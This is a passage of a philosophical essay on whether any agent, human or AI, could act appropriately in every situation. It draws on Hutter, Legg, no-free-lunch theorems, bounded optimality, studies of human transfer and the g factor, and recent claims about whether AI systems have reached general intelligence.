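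We can compare the generality of two agents without a convention or a set of weights when one does at least as well as the other at everything. A phone with a chess program, a phrasebook and a calculator is more general in this sense than any of the three programs alone. A bee and a chess computer can't be compared this way, because each can do things the other can't.

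## Whether any agent could act well in every situation

An agent that did at least as well as every other agent at everything would be the most general agent by any standard. Strong intelligence instead requires appropriate action in every situation, which an agent might manage without being the best at anything. Four arguments suggest that neither kind of agent can exist. How much they prove depends on whether "appropriate" means successful or reasonable, and on which situations "every situation" includes.

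### Choices that cannot be undone

The simplest argument that no agent could act well in every situation comes from Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, in a discussion of how much can be expected of AIXI. An agent must choose 0 or 1 as its first action, with no evidence about which of two environments it is in. In one, choosing 0 sends it to "heaven", where it gets a reward of 1 every turn, and choosing 1 sends it to "hell", where it never gets a reward. In the other, the results are reversed. A hiker with a snakebite would be in much the same position if she had two unlabelled bottles and knew only that one held the antidote and the other poison.

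Suppose the agent chooses 0 with probability q. Over m turns, its expected total reward is qm in the first environment and (1 − q)m in the second. At least one of these totals is no more than m/2, so no agent can expect to do better than random guessing in both environments. Speed, memory and ingenuity make no difference, because the agent has no evidence to reason from. The result holds even for AIXI, which has unlimited computing power.

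The hiker is still a problem for the strong definition even if it requires only that an agent do as well as any agent could. That requirement excuses failure where no action would succeed, as when someone falls out of an aeroplane without a parachute, but one of the hiker's two actions would save her. An agent that always reaches for the left bottle does perfectly if the antidote is on the left, and one that always reaches for the right bottle does perfectly if it is on the right, but no agent is sure to succeed in both situations.

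The defender could instead exclude situations with irreversible choices. Hutter reports better results for "ergodic" environments, roughly those where the agent can always return to any state it has left. In a large class of these, a suitable agent's average reward approaches what it would have earned if it had known the environment from the start. But people make irreversible choices whenever they eat an unfamiliar mushroom or step into a road, so this restriction would rule out many ordinary situations.

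Even when an agent can undo its mistakes, it may not succeed in time. In another of Hutter's examples, only one of many possible answers brings any reward, and wrong answers give no hint about the right one. A lock with a four-digit code works this way. Whatever order an agent tries the 10,000 codes in, some lock will open only on the last attempt. An agent with time for 5,000 attempts will fail on half of the possible locks.

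Hutter suggests counting wrong decisions instead of lost rewards. An agent that chooses hell loses all future reward, but it has made only one wrong decision, and he thinks we shouldn't blame someone too much for a single mistake made with too little information. This is a sensible way to judge an agent, but it gives up the idea that appropriate action has to succeed.

### A sequence that defeats its predictor

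Another argument applies only to computable agents, but it does not need irreversible choices. Suppose a program has to predict each symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s after seeing all the earlier ones. Someone can always write a second program that runs the first one, checks what it is about to predict, and produces the other symbol. If p(x) is the prediction after the string x, the sequence is

x₁ = 1 − p(empty string), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on

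A predictor gets every symbol wrong on its opposite sequence, in which each 0 or 1 is the opposite of what it predicts. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last symbol, its opposite sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0…, which a young child could continue. A programmer could improve the predictor by adding a rule that when the last two symbols differ, the next one will differ again. The new version soon predicts 1, 0, 1, 0… correctly, but it gets every symbol of 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1… wrong. The programmer can fix this too, but each new version has its own opposite sequence.

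In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg points out that predicting at random doesn't avoid the problem. The second program can estimate how likely the predictor is to predict 0 or 1 and output the less likely symbol. The predictor will then be right no more than about half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Legg also asks how complex a predictor must be to learn a wide range of sequences. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. By this standard, even a very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that begins with a million random symbols and continues with 0s forever.

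But a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of about n bits or more. It never learns its opposite sequence, in which each bit is the opposite of what it predicts, so that sequence must have a complexity of more than n bits. A program for the opposite sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to flip each prediction, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

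Predictors of roughly this length exist, but it isn't always possible to identify them mathematically. Legg proves that for any consistent formal system that can express the question, there is a value of n above which the system can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of up to n bits. He estimates this limit at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system. No finite test can establish strong intelligence either, so a computable agent could be extremely general without anyone being able to confirm it.

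Legg traces this kind of learning to Mark Gold's 1967 work on languages. Gold defined a language as any set of strings, and a learner identified a language if it eventually settled on a correct description of it. He showed that no computable learner can identify every computable language, even if a teacher eventually tells it whether each possible string belongs to the language.

Legg thinks his results also apply to agents that choose actions, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards. If an environment rewards correct predictions but always produces the opposite of what the agent predicts, the agent gets no reward. So no computable agent can succeed in every computable environment. This argument doesn't apply to AIXI, because no program can compute AIXI's predictions.

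The environment also needs enough time to run the agent. If a program can produce the nth symbol of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, one fixed and fairly simple predictor will eventually learn the sequence. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts the next symbol from one whose output matches the symbols so far. The sequence that contradicts each of its predictions takes too long to produce, so it is not among the sequences the predictor can learn.

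The argument therefore matters mainly for agents whose surroundings can out-compute them. For example, if a robot takes penalties against a robot goalkeeper that has a copy of its program and a faster computer, the goalkeeper can save every shot unless the first robot chooses left or right at random. Such opponents are possible, which is enough to refute a claim of success in every situation, but most of nature contains nothing that runs a copy of the agent's program to defeat it.

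### Averages over all possible problems

Even an agent with no opponent must assume something about how the cases it has not seen relate to those it has. The best-known results on this are the "no-free-lunch" theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes one that David Wolpert proved in 1996. If every possible way of sorting things into two classes is equally likely, every learner classifies 50% of unseen cases correctly on average. In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready published similar theorems for optimisation, the search for the best of many possible solutions. They showed that no search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

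Suppose a forager finds two unfamiliar mushrooms, A and B. There are four possibilities, which the theorem treats as equally likely. The table gives the number of correct guesses for two foragers.

| Truth | Guesses that both are edible | Guesses that only A is edible |
|---|---|---|
| Both edible | 2 | 1 |
| Only A edible | 1 | 2 |
| Only B edible | 1 | 0 |
| Neither edible | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

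The other two possible pairs of guesses also average one right, and so does any method of choosing among the four pairs. Even if a thousand mushrooms with white spots have all been poisonous, the next one is edible in half of the possible continuations, so an expert in such a world would do no better than someone who had never seen a mushroom.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject definitions of AGI that claim true generality, citing Wolpert and Macready to argue that no single algorithm works best for every problem. But an agent can act appropriately without being the best available. A family doctor may treat a rash well even though a dermatologist would do it better. The 50% average is a more serious problem for strong intelligence, because an agent that does no better than chance on unseen cases is not competent.

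The main reply is that the actual world does not resemble a random draw from all possible worlds. Goldblum and colleagues point out that almost every string drawn at random has no pattern, and at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, whatever its length. Real data are different. When the researchers trained neural networks on photographs and tables of data, they could use the networks to compress the correct labels to well below the length random labels would need.

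Goldblum and colleagues also found that a bias towards simple patterns can be useful far from the problems a system was designed for. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks built to recognise pictures. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the researchers could prove that the networks would do well on new cases. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complex ones, and even untrained language models with random settings gave higher probabilities to simple sequences.

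A program can choose the right learner for each problem, so people don't have to. It does this by trying several learners on data it has held back and keeping the most accurate one. The program and its candidates together count as a single learner. Goldblum and colleagues report that this method of choosing works well even with many candidates.

This is good evidence that one learner can handle many of the problems people care about. It is weaker evidence about the world in general, because people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern. It also can't show that simple patterns will continue, since all the data come from the past. David Hume raised this problem with learning from experience in the eighteenth century, and a preference for simplicity doesn't solve it.

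Legg and Hutter give a similar reply in *Universal Intelligence* to a critic who thought the no-free-lunch theorems made universal intelligence impossible. Their measure does not weight all environments equally, so the theorems don't apply to it. This answers the objection for a weighted average, but the strong definition requires an agent to act well in every situation. Goldblum and colleagues describe another theorem that makes no assumption about which problems are common. For every learner, there is some problem on which it will probably do badly, although another learner would get everything right.

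If "any situation" includes every logically possible one, this theorem refutes strong intelligence as success. A defender could restrict the definition to situations that can arise in the actual world, where such problems may be rare or absent. But we can't easily tell which situations can arise, and the hiker's choice between two bottles is one of them.

### Limits of time and memory

Every physical agent also has limited memory, which is why nobody could build Block's giant table. No physical agent could learn to classify objects by 300 features, each present or absent, if the correct answers followed no pattern, because it would have to store a separate answer for each of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations.

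This result has limited importance because it concerns patternless problems that nobody needs to solve. Lack of time, however, can prevent an agent from solving even problems with a clear pattern. The multiplication method taught in school works for numbers with a trillion digits, but every physical computer has a top speed, so some deadlines are too short for it to finish. Energy is a similar limit, since a robot whose battery is about to run out can't complete a long calculation.

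Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argues that brains are general because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Even if he is right, that does not show that brains have strong intelligence, because a situation can include a deadline. A taxi driver who works out too late how to avoid a cyclist has not acted appropriately. Finite resources therefore prevent any physical agent from succeeding in every situation, though this limit does not apply to an abstract agent like AIXI.

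### Judging programs instead of actions

If requiring success is too demanding, a defender can require only that the agent act reasonably. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes several ways to make this precise. A "perfectly rational" agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, given the information it has. It need not know everything, so the hiker could meet this standard by picking either bottle. But working out the best action takes time, and Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist except in trivial environments.

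We could require only that the agent eventually find the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program can do this in principle, but Russell and Subramanian note that it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The agent could save time by first working out which calculations are worth doing, but this also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. The difficulty resembles Ryle's regress, in which every intelligent action needs an earlier intelligent act of thinking.

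Russell and Subramanian therefore judge the agent's whole program instead of its separate actions or calculations. A machine M can run only a finite set of programs, L(M). If V(l, M, E) is how well program l does when M runs it in environment E, then a "bounded-optimal" program is

l* = the program l in L(M) with the highest V(l, M, E)

Suppose a sorting machine receives a letter every half second and can run either of two programs. The slow program reads 99% of addresses correctly but needs a full second for each, so it gets through only half of the letters and sorts 49.5% of the total correctly. The fast program needs a fifth of a second and is right 90% of the time. The fast program is bounded-optimal on this machine, although the slow one reads each address more accurately. On a machine three times as fast, the slow program would keep up and be the better choice.

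Some program always meets this standard, because a finite set of programs must contain at least one that none of the others beats. Finding such a program is hard, because even a machine with room for a program of just 8,000 bits could run any of up to 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ programs. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct bounded-optimal programs for some simple machines, using automated mail sorting as an example. For more complex systems, they propose a weaker standard that a single program can meet whatever the deadlines are.

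### Which versions of strong intelligence remain

If "appropriate" means successful, strong intelligence is impossible. The hiker's choice alone shows this, and it applies to every agent, however powerful. The conclusion holds even if most of the world is orderly, because an orderly world can still contain two identical bottles.

If "appropriate" means reasonable given the evidence, with no allowance for limited computing power, an abstract agent could meet the definition but no physical agent could. AIXI meets it by definition once someone has chosen a prior. The choice matters because under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, even eating every mushroom one finds can count as reasonable. The evidence that real data have simple patterns is a reason to reject such priors, but it does not identify one correct prior.

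If "appropriate" means reasonable given both the evidence and the agent's resources, a physical agent could act appropriately in every situation. Bounded optimality is the most exact version of this idea, but it does not by itself solve the problem of the two bottles. A program that reaches for the left bottle is optimal in one environment and fatal in the other, so no program is bounded-optimal in both. The problem disappears only if E is a weighted mixture of the environments that the evidence allows. With equal weights, reaching for either bottle is optimal. The defender therefore has to choose weights, just as AIXI needs a prior. The definition also needs a minimum like Wang's, because even a machine that can only beep or stay silent has a bounded-optimal program for any mixture of environments.

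The best program overall may also fail reliably in some situations. A sorting machine might misread every address in a rare script because a program that could read it would be too slow for the other letters. Russell and Subramanian compare their approach to a change in moral philosophy, from judging individual acts by their consequences to judging general policies. On this view, the machine's response to the rare script is appropriate because it comes from the best policy available to it. That is a reasonable way to evaluate a designer's choice of program, but it is strange to say that the machine acts appropriately each time it sends one of these letters to the wrong city.

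Physical agents can therefore meet only a considerably weaker version of the original definition. This version requires a sufficiently capable machine to run the best program it can for a stated mixture of environments. If that mixture is Legg and Hutter's weighted set of all computable environments, the best program is the one with the highest universal intelligence that the machine can run. Removing the machine's limits gives AIXI. The limited machine's program could be competent across an enormous range of situations, but it would still fail in some.

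## Whether human beings are an instance of strong intelligence

Human beings are the usual example of an agent that can cope with almost anything. In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed publicly about whether human intelligence is general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised and says only seems general to us. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains "extremely general", though he accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning.

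Neither Hassabis nor LeCun claimed that people act appropriately in every situation. But Hassabis's reason for calling brains general refers to everything computable, so if his reasoning is right, people come much closer to strong intelligence than LeCun allows.

### Running any program and learning any regularity

Hassabis argues that brains, like large AI models, are approximately Turing machines, and that brains could therefore learn anything computable. A Turing machine is an abstract computer with unlimited memory that Turing described in 1936. A suitable Turing machine can run any program that any computer can run, and computer scientists call a system with this ability "Turing-complete".

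The comparison is plausible for following instructions. A person with enough time and paper can work through any program one step at a time, and Turing based his machine on a human clerk doing calculations. But some extremely simple systems are Turing-complete too, including Rule 110, which nobody would call intelligent. It is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours.

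Learning a regularity is different, because the learner has to find the program. A boy who is told to start at 1 and keep doubling and adding 1 can easily write 1, 3, 7, 15, 31. A girl who sees only 1, 3, 7, 15 has to work out the rule herself, and being able to follow it once she knows it doesn't help her find it.

Extra time and memory don't remove this difference. Every computable learner has an opposite sequence, which a program can produce but the learner can never learn. So if a brain is a Turing machine, there are computable regularities it cannot learn, which counts against what Hassabis infers from comparing the two. He may mean only that for each regularity there is some course of teaching after which a person could follow it. This is easier to believe, but then the person's success is partly due to the teacher.

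Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, deny confusing the two kinds of intelligence and say that people have neither. They doubt that brains are Turing-complete, but argue that even if they were, limited memory, time and attention would still restrict people to "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They say people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

This is true of every physical agent, so it gives no reason to think that people are more specialised than bees or chess computers.

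### Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess

Goldfeder and colleagues also use human abilities to argue that people are specialised. They distinguish two claims about human generality. One is that an ordinary educated person can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in any task they choose, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They think both claims are circular, because anyone who makes them defines generality by what people do well and then treats people as the model of it.

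Goldfeder and colleagues answer the first claim by asking an ordinary person to play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. They answer the second with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. He has specialised in chess as successfully as any human being, yet computers play far better, and it isn't particularly hard to write a program that beats him. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun attributes this to brains being too slow and having too little memory to search through the tree of possible moves.

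Carlsen is still competent at chess by most standards, but he will reliably fail if he has to win a match against a top program, and so will everyone else. If "appropriate" means successful, this is enough to show that people lack strong intelligence. Unlike the hiker choosing between two bottles, Carlsen has all the relevant information, because he can see the whole board.

The example is weaker evidence that people are specialised. An agent that was fairly good at everything and the best at nothing would also lose to a specialist in every contest. A task that people could not learn at all would be better evidence. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which many animals do much better than people, but people can learn even this to some extent. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes.

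Hassabis answered the chess argument by pointing out that people invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Aircraft design falls within that range only if the range is defined so loosely, perhaps as "making tools", that it is hardly narrow.

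### Arithmetic in markets and schools

If human intelligence is general, people should be able to apply what they learn in one kind of situation to another, which psychologists call transfer. Arithmetic seems well suited to transfer, since 3 × 40 is 120 whether or not the numbers refer to coconuts.

Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, studied five children aged 9 to 15 who sold goods in the streets of Recife, Brazil. Researchers posed as customers and asked what various purchases would cost, and the children answered 98.2% correctly. Within a week, the researchers gave them a formal test based on the same problems. The children solved 73.7% of the word problems, but only 36.8% of the sums with no context. One child, in a case quoted in *Street math and diglossia* (2017), worked out the price of three coconuts at 40 cruzeiros each by counting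 "40, 80, 120". In the formal test, she answered 70 for 40 × 3, explaining that one lowers the zero and that 4 and 3 make 7.

Five children are too few to show how common this is. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Undercover buyers asked for unusual quantities so the children couldn't rely on memorised prices. A buyer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out 16 + 21 = 37 and give 163 rupees in change. In each of three such purchases, at least 95% of the 201 children in Kolkata were right by their second attempt, and most did the sums in their heads.

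Only 32% of the same children could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number on paper, although most had stayed in school long enough to be taught how. When the researchers read out similar division problems, only 3% could solve them, so the difficulty was not just with reading or writing.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested 471 schoolchildren with no experience of selling, who had the opposite pattern of strengths.

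| Task in Delhi | Market children correct | Schoolchildren correct |
|---|---|---|
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Abstract subtraction and division, read aloud | 45% | 59% |
| Story about a boy buying two vegetables, no pen or paper | 36% | 1% |

The researchers checked several other explanations. Encouragement made the market children less stressed but no more accurate at abstract subtraction. Prizes did not improve the schoolchildren's results, and hints helped neither group. The table doesn't isolate the effect of market work, because the schoolchildren in one comparison were also a full grade ahead on average. But differences between the groups can't explain why the same child succeeds at a stall and fails at an easier problem on paper.

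The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because some of the skill did transfer. In Delhi, 96% of the market children could solve a problem about their own goods at the usual price, and 88% still could when the price changed. When given additions and multiplications with the same numbers, the children got 72% right in a concrete setting and 64% in an abstract one. This gap is much smaller than the one between market sums and written division. Banerjee and colleagues think the children did badly on abstract problems mainly because they fell back on school methods they had only half learned.

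Limited memory or speed doesn't easily explain these failures. A child who can subtract 37 from 200 in her head has a method that would work for most simple subtractions on paper, but she doesn't use it there. People therefore seem to fall short even of the weaker version of strong intelligence, which requires only the best program a brain can run. Even the best program might miss some connections, because searching memory for a useful method in every new situation takes time. But that is a guess, and it is hard to believe that it explains why someone would answer 70 to 40 × 3.

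Both studies measured what children could already do. They give much less information about what the same children could learn with good teaching, which is what matters for definitions such as Chollet's.

### Whether training improves everything

If people had one all-purpose capacity that practice could strengthen, training it should improve their performance at many things. Several commercial programs rely on this idea, including Cogmed, which trains working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, combined 637 effects from 50 studies and found almost no "far transfer", which is improvement in abilities other than the one trained, such as attention and intelligence.

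Sala and Gobet, in *Working memory training in typically developing children*, analysed data on 2,375 children. Training improved performance on other memory tasks by a small to medium amount, and the improvement was larger the more a task resembled the training. Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined earlier meta-analyses and found no real far transfer from any program or in any age group. They also warn that significant results from small studies have a good chance of being false positives.

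Schooling may be an exception. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each additional year of education raises IQ scores by one to five points. But schools teach many things over many years, so the gain could come from a large number of narrow improvements.

The training studies are good evidence against a general capacity that grows with exercise, but they don't rule out one that practice doesn't change. Practising with an eye chart doesn't improve anyone's eyesight, but good eyesight still helps with reading, driving and archery.

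### What the g factor can and cannot show

The best-known evidence for a stable general capacity comes from correlations between mental tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Later researchers have repeatedly found this pattern, with tests as different as vocabulary and mental rotation of shapes. The g factor summarises these correlations in a single number for each person.

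In the simplest model, a person's score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢ · g + eᵢ

where g is the common factor, λᵢ is how strongly the test depends on it, and eᵢ covers everything specific to that test. If scores are on a standard scale and the specific parts are independent, the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ. Two tests that each have λ = 0.7 therefore correlate at 0.49.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations between tests could arise even if g is not a single capacity that people use in every test. Suppose the mind contains 100 independent small processes, and each test uses 50 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25. If the processes vary equally between people and a score is the sum of the processes used, the correlation is 25/50 = 0.5. This is almost the same as in the first model, although no process is used in every test.

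Similarly, cars with better brakes tend to have better headlights, because expensive cars have better parts, but no single part both stops the car and lights the road.

The g factor also describes only differences between people. If everyone had exactly the same all-purpose capacity, it would cause no differences in their scores, so the correlations between test scores would not reveal it. The factor can't reveal tasks that nobody can do, since test makers leave those out. So a high g doesn't mean that a person can handle any situation, and weak correlations wouldn't count against human generality.

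The correlations do show that a single figure for human mental ability is informative, contrary to Ryle's comparison with British Railways. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about a single scale are therefore less serious when we compare people with each other than when we compare them with machines.

Correlations between abilities seem to be weaker in other animals. Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations in a 2020 meta-analysis and found an average of about 0.19, which they considered relatively weak support for general intelligence. A correlation of 0.19 means that differences in one ability account for less than 4% of the variation in another.

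Unreliable tests could explain part of this result. If animals' scores vary so much from day to day that each test has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.38 would appear as 0.19. These figures also come from comparing animals with others of their own species, so they don't measure how versatile any one animal is. If all the members of a very versatile species did equally well on each test, there would be no differences to correlate.

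### Universal explainers

A better argument that human intelligence is general starts from what people have managed to understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". He argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they have the right knowledge, and that they can create this knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses.

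Deutsch rejects the objection that an alien could understand things that are beyond any human being. If the alien merely thinks faster or remembers more, he says, people can make up the difference with computers. If its understanding is supposed to differ in kind, he thinks the objection amounts to saying that part of the world can't be explained, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

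The reply about speed and memory is reasonable, though a person who worked through the alien's calculations might not understand them. Searle imagined a man who produces sensible Chinese sentences by following rules, without understanding any Chinese. The second reply is less convincing. A dog can't understand an eclipse, but eclipses can be explained. Deutsch would say that people are universal explainers and dogs are not, but that is what the objector doubts.

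Some AI safety researchers defend a related view, that general intelligence is a property a system either has or lacks, much as a system is either Turing-complete or not. On this view, a mind with general intelligence can form new concepts and build others from them. A chess player groups a long series of moves into a strategy, and an economist treats a crowd of traders as a market without following each trader. Working memory limits how much people can consider at once, but grouping things this way, with the help of pen and paper, lets them reason about much more.

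The evidence for this view is that people have not yet found anything they cannot model. They can also usually work out why an animal behaves as it does. If every species had only its own specialised abilities, we might expect octopuses, for example, to carry out successful plans that no human observer could understand.

This is some evidence that human understanding is unusually broad, but people could easily overlook regularities they are unable to grasp. Some they know about have also defeated them for a long time. Biologists spent decades trying to predict the shapes of proteins, and a machine-learning program eventually did much better than any method people had devised by hand. (People did write the learning program, so Deutsch could count this as a human success.)

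The comparison with Turing-completeness raises another difficulty. Rule 110, a very simple cellular automaton, is Turing-complete, so a threshold of this kind may be very low, and a system above it could still be bad at nearly everything.

Even if Deutsch is right about explanation, people may not have strong intelligence, because situations have deadlines. According to Deutsch, a doctor during the Black Death was a universal explainer who could in principle have discovered what caused the plague. But the doctor's patients had only days to live, and nobody identified the bacterium until 1894.

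### An archipelago of experts

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) argues that human intelligence consists largely of separate, specialised skills. He is responding to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who say that intelligence means doing "more with less", as when physicists use the inverse square law for both gravity and electricity. Kilov thinks hardly anyone meets this standard. Most people solve problems by applying patterns they have already learned, and they often miss connections between problems.

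He describes a 1980 experiment by Gick and Holyoak. Participants first read about a general who split his army into small groups, which converged on a fortress along separate mined roads. They then had to find a way to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also damage healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. When the story appeared as part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 participants found the solution. In another version, the researchers told participants to use the story as a hint, and all of them solved the problem.

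Experts can be surprisingly limited too. Experienced surgeons did no better than less experienced ones on a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery. Radiologists, who search medical images for a living, were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a picture book. The best bridge players had the most trouble adapting when researchers changed the rules, and expert accountants struggled more than novices with a new tax law. Kilov compares expertise to a corkscrew, whose shape makes it better than a pocketknife at opening wine but useless for almost everything else.

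Kilov argues that experts seem flexible because they have met so many variations that a case which looks new to an observer is familiar to them. He accepts that people sometimes apply one idea across different fields, but thinks this is rare.

His evidence makes it hard to believe that people automatically apply what they know wherever it would help, but it doesn't clearly show that they lack a general capacity to learn. The participants in Gick and Holyoak's experiment could use the story once they knew it was relevant. Surgeons who had already practised on the simulator did better on it, so surgeons could learn the skill. And the same child might have become a surgeon, an accountant or a bridge player, depending on their upbringing. Even if adults' skills are separate from one another, the ability to learn so many different skills is fairly general.

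Kilov also argues that creative breakthroughs come from producing many ideas without knowing which are good, then keeping the few that succeed. For example, a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to be any one in the sequence of their publications. He compares people with repeated successes to people who get at least 15 heads in 20 coin tosses. He estimates that about ten people in ten thousand would do so by chance, but the correct figure is about 207, which helps his argument. This account fits Deutsch's view quite well, since Deutsch also thinks that people create knowledge by guessing and rejecting bad guesses. Trial and error can have a very wide range even if it is slow and wasteful.

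Kilov concludes that if separate skills count as intelligence in people, a machine made of millions of specialised modules, which he calls an "archipelago of experts", should count as generally intelligent. The comparison is fair if general intelligence means competence across a wide but limited range. But like the phone with three programs, the machine would need some way to choose the right module, and it would fail wherever no module applied. If people are also like this, their many situation-specific competences may be enough for general intelligence but not for strong intelligence.

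### One person or many

Hassabis's examples, science and the Boeing 747, are the work of many people over many years. The comparison with a Turing machine also depends on tools, because a person without paper soon forgets the earlier steps of a long calculation. It is therefore unclear whether individuals have the breadth that people attribute to human intelligence.

Tools can change how people compare, even within one activity. Kilov reports that in 1998 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could use computers. He drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary chess a month earlier. The computers calculated tactics for both players, and Kasparov thought this had cancelled his advantage.

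Knowledge from other people can matter even more. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died near Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for many generations. The explorers ate flour made from nardoo, a local fern, but probably didn't prepare it safely. The Yandruwandha could survive there without better brains because earlier generations had already learned how to use the plant.

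If we count a whole society as one agent, as Barack and Jaegle's idea of an agent-in-context allows, it can handle a far wider range of situations than any individual can. For most familiar kinds of problem, someone in a large society knows what to do. But the society is competent only if that person hears about the problem in time, so it can't help a hiker alone with two unlabelled bottles. Societies also face new diseases that nobody yet knows how to treat, so they don't have strong intelligence either.

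Individuals still contribute an ability that their society can't supply, which is to learn competences that others have worked out. A pilot can learn to fly a 747 without being able to design one, and a traveller could have learned from the Yandruwandha how to prepare nardoo. A dog raised among the same people would learn neither. This ability is probably a large part of what makes people seem so general. It belongs to the individual brain, but a person who grew up without language or teachers would have little chance to use it.

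## Whether current AI systems are an instance of strong intelligence

An AI system could match people at everything they do and still lack strong intelligence, because people lack it too. Public debate about current systems is mostly about whether they have reached the human level. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, argues that they have. It concludes that "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

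### Judging machines as we judge people

Chen and colleagues look for increasingly demanding evidence rather than one decisive test, which, as Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises their argument, is also how people judge each other's intelligence. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. They think the leading language models already meet both. The highest tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people achieve, and they don't think general intelligence has to exceed human abilities.

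*Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* also assumes that people have general intelligence. It calls the opposite view coherent and interesting, but sets it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. If people have general intelligence, any standard for it that they can't meet is too high, including acting appropriately in any situation. The paper's claim could therefore be correct even if no AI system has strong intelligence.

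Its weakest step is the inference from test results to general ability. A girl who wins a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly remember what her teacher told her last week, although the olympiad doesn't test this. We can infer this from what we know about people. The same medal is weaker evidence about a machine, which may lack an ability that every human medallist has.

Chen and colleagues complain of sceptics who are "always predicting failure just beyond current achievements". The complaint is fair when someone adds a new requirement whenever a machine meets the old ones, but it doesn't apply to someone who writes down the requirements in advance.

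### Ten abilities of an educated adult

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published such a list in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from correlations between test scores. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

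OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for two of the abilities but zero for long-term memory storage, roughly the ability to keep what one learns. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that people who claim that AGI has arrived often invoke the standard of the educated adult, but that these systems fail it because they would have to match such an adult in every ability.

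The total score doesn't show which abilities are missing. A system that scored zero on memory storage and full marks on everything else would total 90%, as would a system that scored 90% on each ability. But the system without memory storage might not remember its colleagues' names from one day to the next.

Chen and colleagues could reply that people with severe amnesia can't store new memories either, yet many of them are clearly intelligent. This is true, but most of them can no longer do everything an educated adult can. The two groups therefore disagree partly about whether one missing ability disqualifies a system, and more testing won't settle that question.

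Another difficulty, raised in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, is that the definition doesn't state whether a system may wait for a prompt. A program that answers every question about fires correctly may be useless in a burning kitchen if nobody asks it anything.

GPT-5 is now several versions old, so its 57% is no guide to current systems.

### Games without instructions

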